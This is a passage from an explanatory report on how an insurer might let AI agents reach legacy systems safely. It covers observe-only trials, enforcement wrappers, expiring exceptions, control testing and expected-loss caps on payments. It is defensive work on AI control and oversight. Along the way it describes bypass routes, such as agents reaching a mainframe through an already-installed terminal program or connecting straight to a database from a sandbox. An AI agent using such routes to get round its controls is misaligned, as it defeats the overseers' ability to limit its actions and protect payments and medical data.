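An insurer can also delay connecting an agent to its mainframe, but the delay protects the insurer only if agents on the clerks' PCs can't open the terminal program already installed there. The comparison with past retrofits is therefore strongest for old systems that people and programs can already reach in many ways, and weakest for a modern service that can identify the agent and refuse it by default.

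### An order of work for the insurer

The insurer should start by listing the routes to each of its four systems. For the mainframe, the list includes the terminal program on the clerks' PCs, and for the database, every copy of the service account's password. OpenAI recommends also recording each agent's accountable owner, its purpose, and the systems, data and actions available to it.

The next step, observe-only mode, needs some care with agents. The insurer can safely record which existing database connections a new rule would block, because the website and the nightly reports keep running as before. But if a new agent makes a bad payment in this mode, the control records the payment and lets it through. The agent should instead propose each action while the clerk does the real work. The wrapper can then record which proposals it would have refused, and the clerk can mark which ones it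 should have refused.

After that, the insurer can open access through enforcement points, starting with the least harmful actions:

| System | What the agent can do at first | What the insurer needs before allowing more |
|---|---|---|
| Email service | Read one mailbox and draft replies for a clerk to send | A check on recipients and attachments |
| File server | Receive one claim's repair estimate through a tool, if the files have a reliable index | A way to separate other documents from medical reports |
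| Claims database | Look up a claim through the wrapper | A separate account for the agent, or a shared account that works only from approved machines |
| Mainframe | Prepare payment details for a clerk to enter | A wrapper that checks the payee and amount and limits the hourly total, with no other terminal access for the agent |

Some work won't fit these limits. For example, the claims department may want the agent to search a folder that has no index. If the insurer allows this, a named manager should be responsible for the exception, and the file server should end the access automatically after a set period, such as 90 days, unless the manager renews it. A reminder isn't enough, because Google's exceptions grew despite a rule that they must expire. OpenAI also recommends telling operators which control blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

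The insurer then has to keep testing the controls. One test is to try to bypass the wrapper and connect to the database directly from the agent's sandbox. OpenAI recommends practising the response to a compromised tool and to an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The insurer should add a drill in which staff stop the agent and remove a dummy payment from the mainframe's queue before the overnight run.

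Finally, managers need a coverage report that includes the consequences of each gap. Even if 36 of 40 routes are covered, one of the four open routes might allow payments. OpenAI suggests identifying the most serious outcome an agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. For the payment route, that might be a £200,000 payout before a clerk reviews anything.

The costs below are judgements, because they will vary greatly between organisations. The order of the steps is an inference from how earlier projects went wrong.

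| Step | Main cost | Evidence or inference |
|---|---|---|
| List the routes | Time from the few people who know the old systems | Evidence: federal audits and Google's migration found that poor inventories caused delays |
| Observe before enforcing | A delay of at least a quarter, while clerks still do the work | Evidence for network rules, from Google; inference for agents |
| Open access only through an enforcement point | Building the wrapper and updating it for each new task | Evidence from tests with modern tools; inference for old systems |
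| Give exceptions an owner and an expiry date | Managers' time, and interruptions when an exception lapses | Some evidence, from Google's experience; inference that it would work as well elsewhere |
| Keep testing the controls | Staff time and false alarms | Evidence that controls fail silently, as at Equifax; inference that regular tests would catch it in time |
| Report coverage by route and consequence | More work, and figures that look worse | Inference from the arithmetic of open routes and from misleading counts in audits |
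| Ask for fewer approvals | Some bad actions will go ahead without a person seeing them | Evidence from Anthropic's experiment with coders; inference for clerks |
| Pause the agent after repeated refusals | Interrupted work | Inference |

### When waiting costs more

Waiting for complete coverage has drawbacks too. Clerks carry on with slow manual work and make mistakes of their own, and garages wait for their money. Some employees will use agents anyway, without any of the insurer's controls. An imperfect control can be safer than a strict one if people would avoid the strict one. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely.

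Suppose the agent would save the insurer £10,000 a month. If it only drafts emails, and there is a 1% chance each month of a mistake that costs £200,000, the expected loss is £2,000 a month, so it makes sense to start. If it can make unlimited payments, and there is a 1% chance each month of losing £5 million, the expected loss is £50,000 a month, so the insurer should wait.

The insurer can't reliably estimate that 1%, because the published incidents don't give a rate. It has more control over the size of the loss. The mainframe, or a wrapper that the agent can't bypass, could stop the agent's payments once they total £20,000, until a clerk has reviewed them. If the clerk reviews them once a month, even a 10% monthly chance of losing the full amount would cost £2,000 a month on average. The insurer could reasonably accept that while it works on the remaining gaps.

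This weakens the recommendation to keep agents off every uncovered route. An agent can use one if the worst likely result is small and the insurer can fix it. A cap works for money, which the insurer can count and sometimes recover, but nobody can take back a leaked medical report. The agent should therefore stay out of the claims folder until the insurer can dependably block its access to those reports, even if that requires months of indexing files whose names don't describe their contents.
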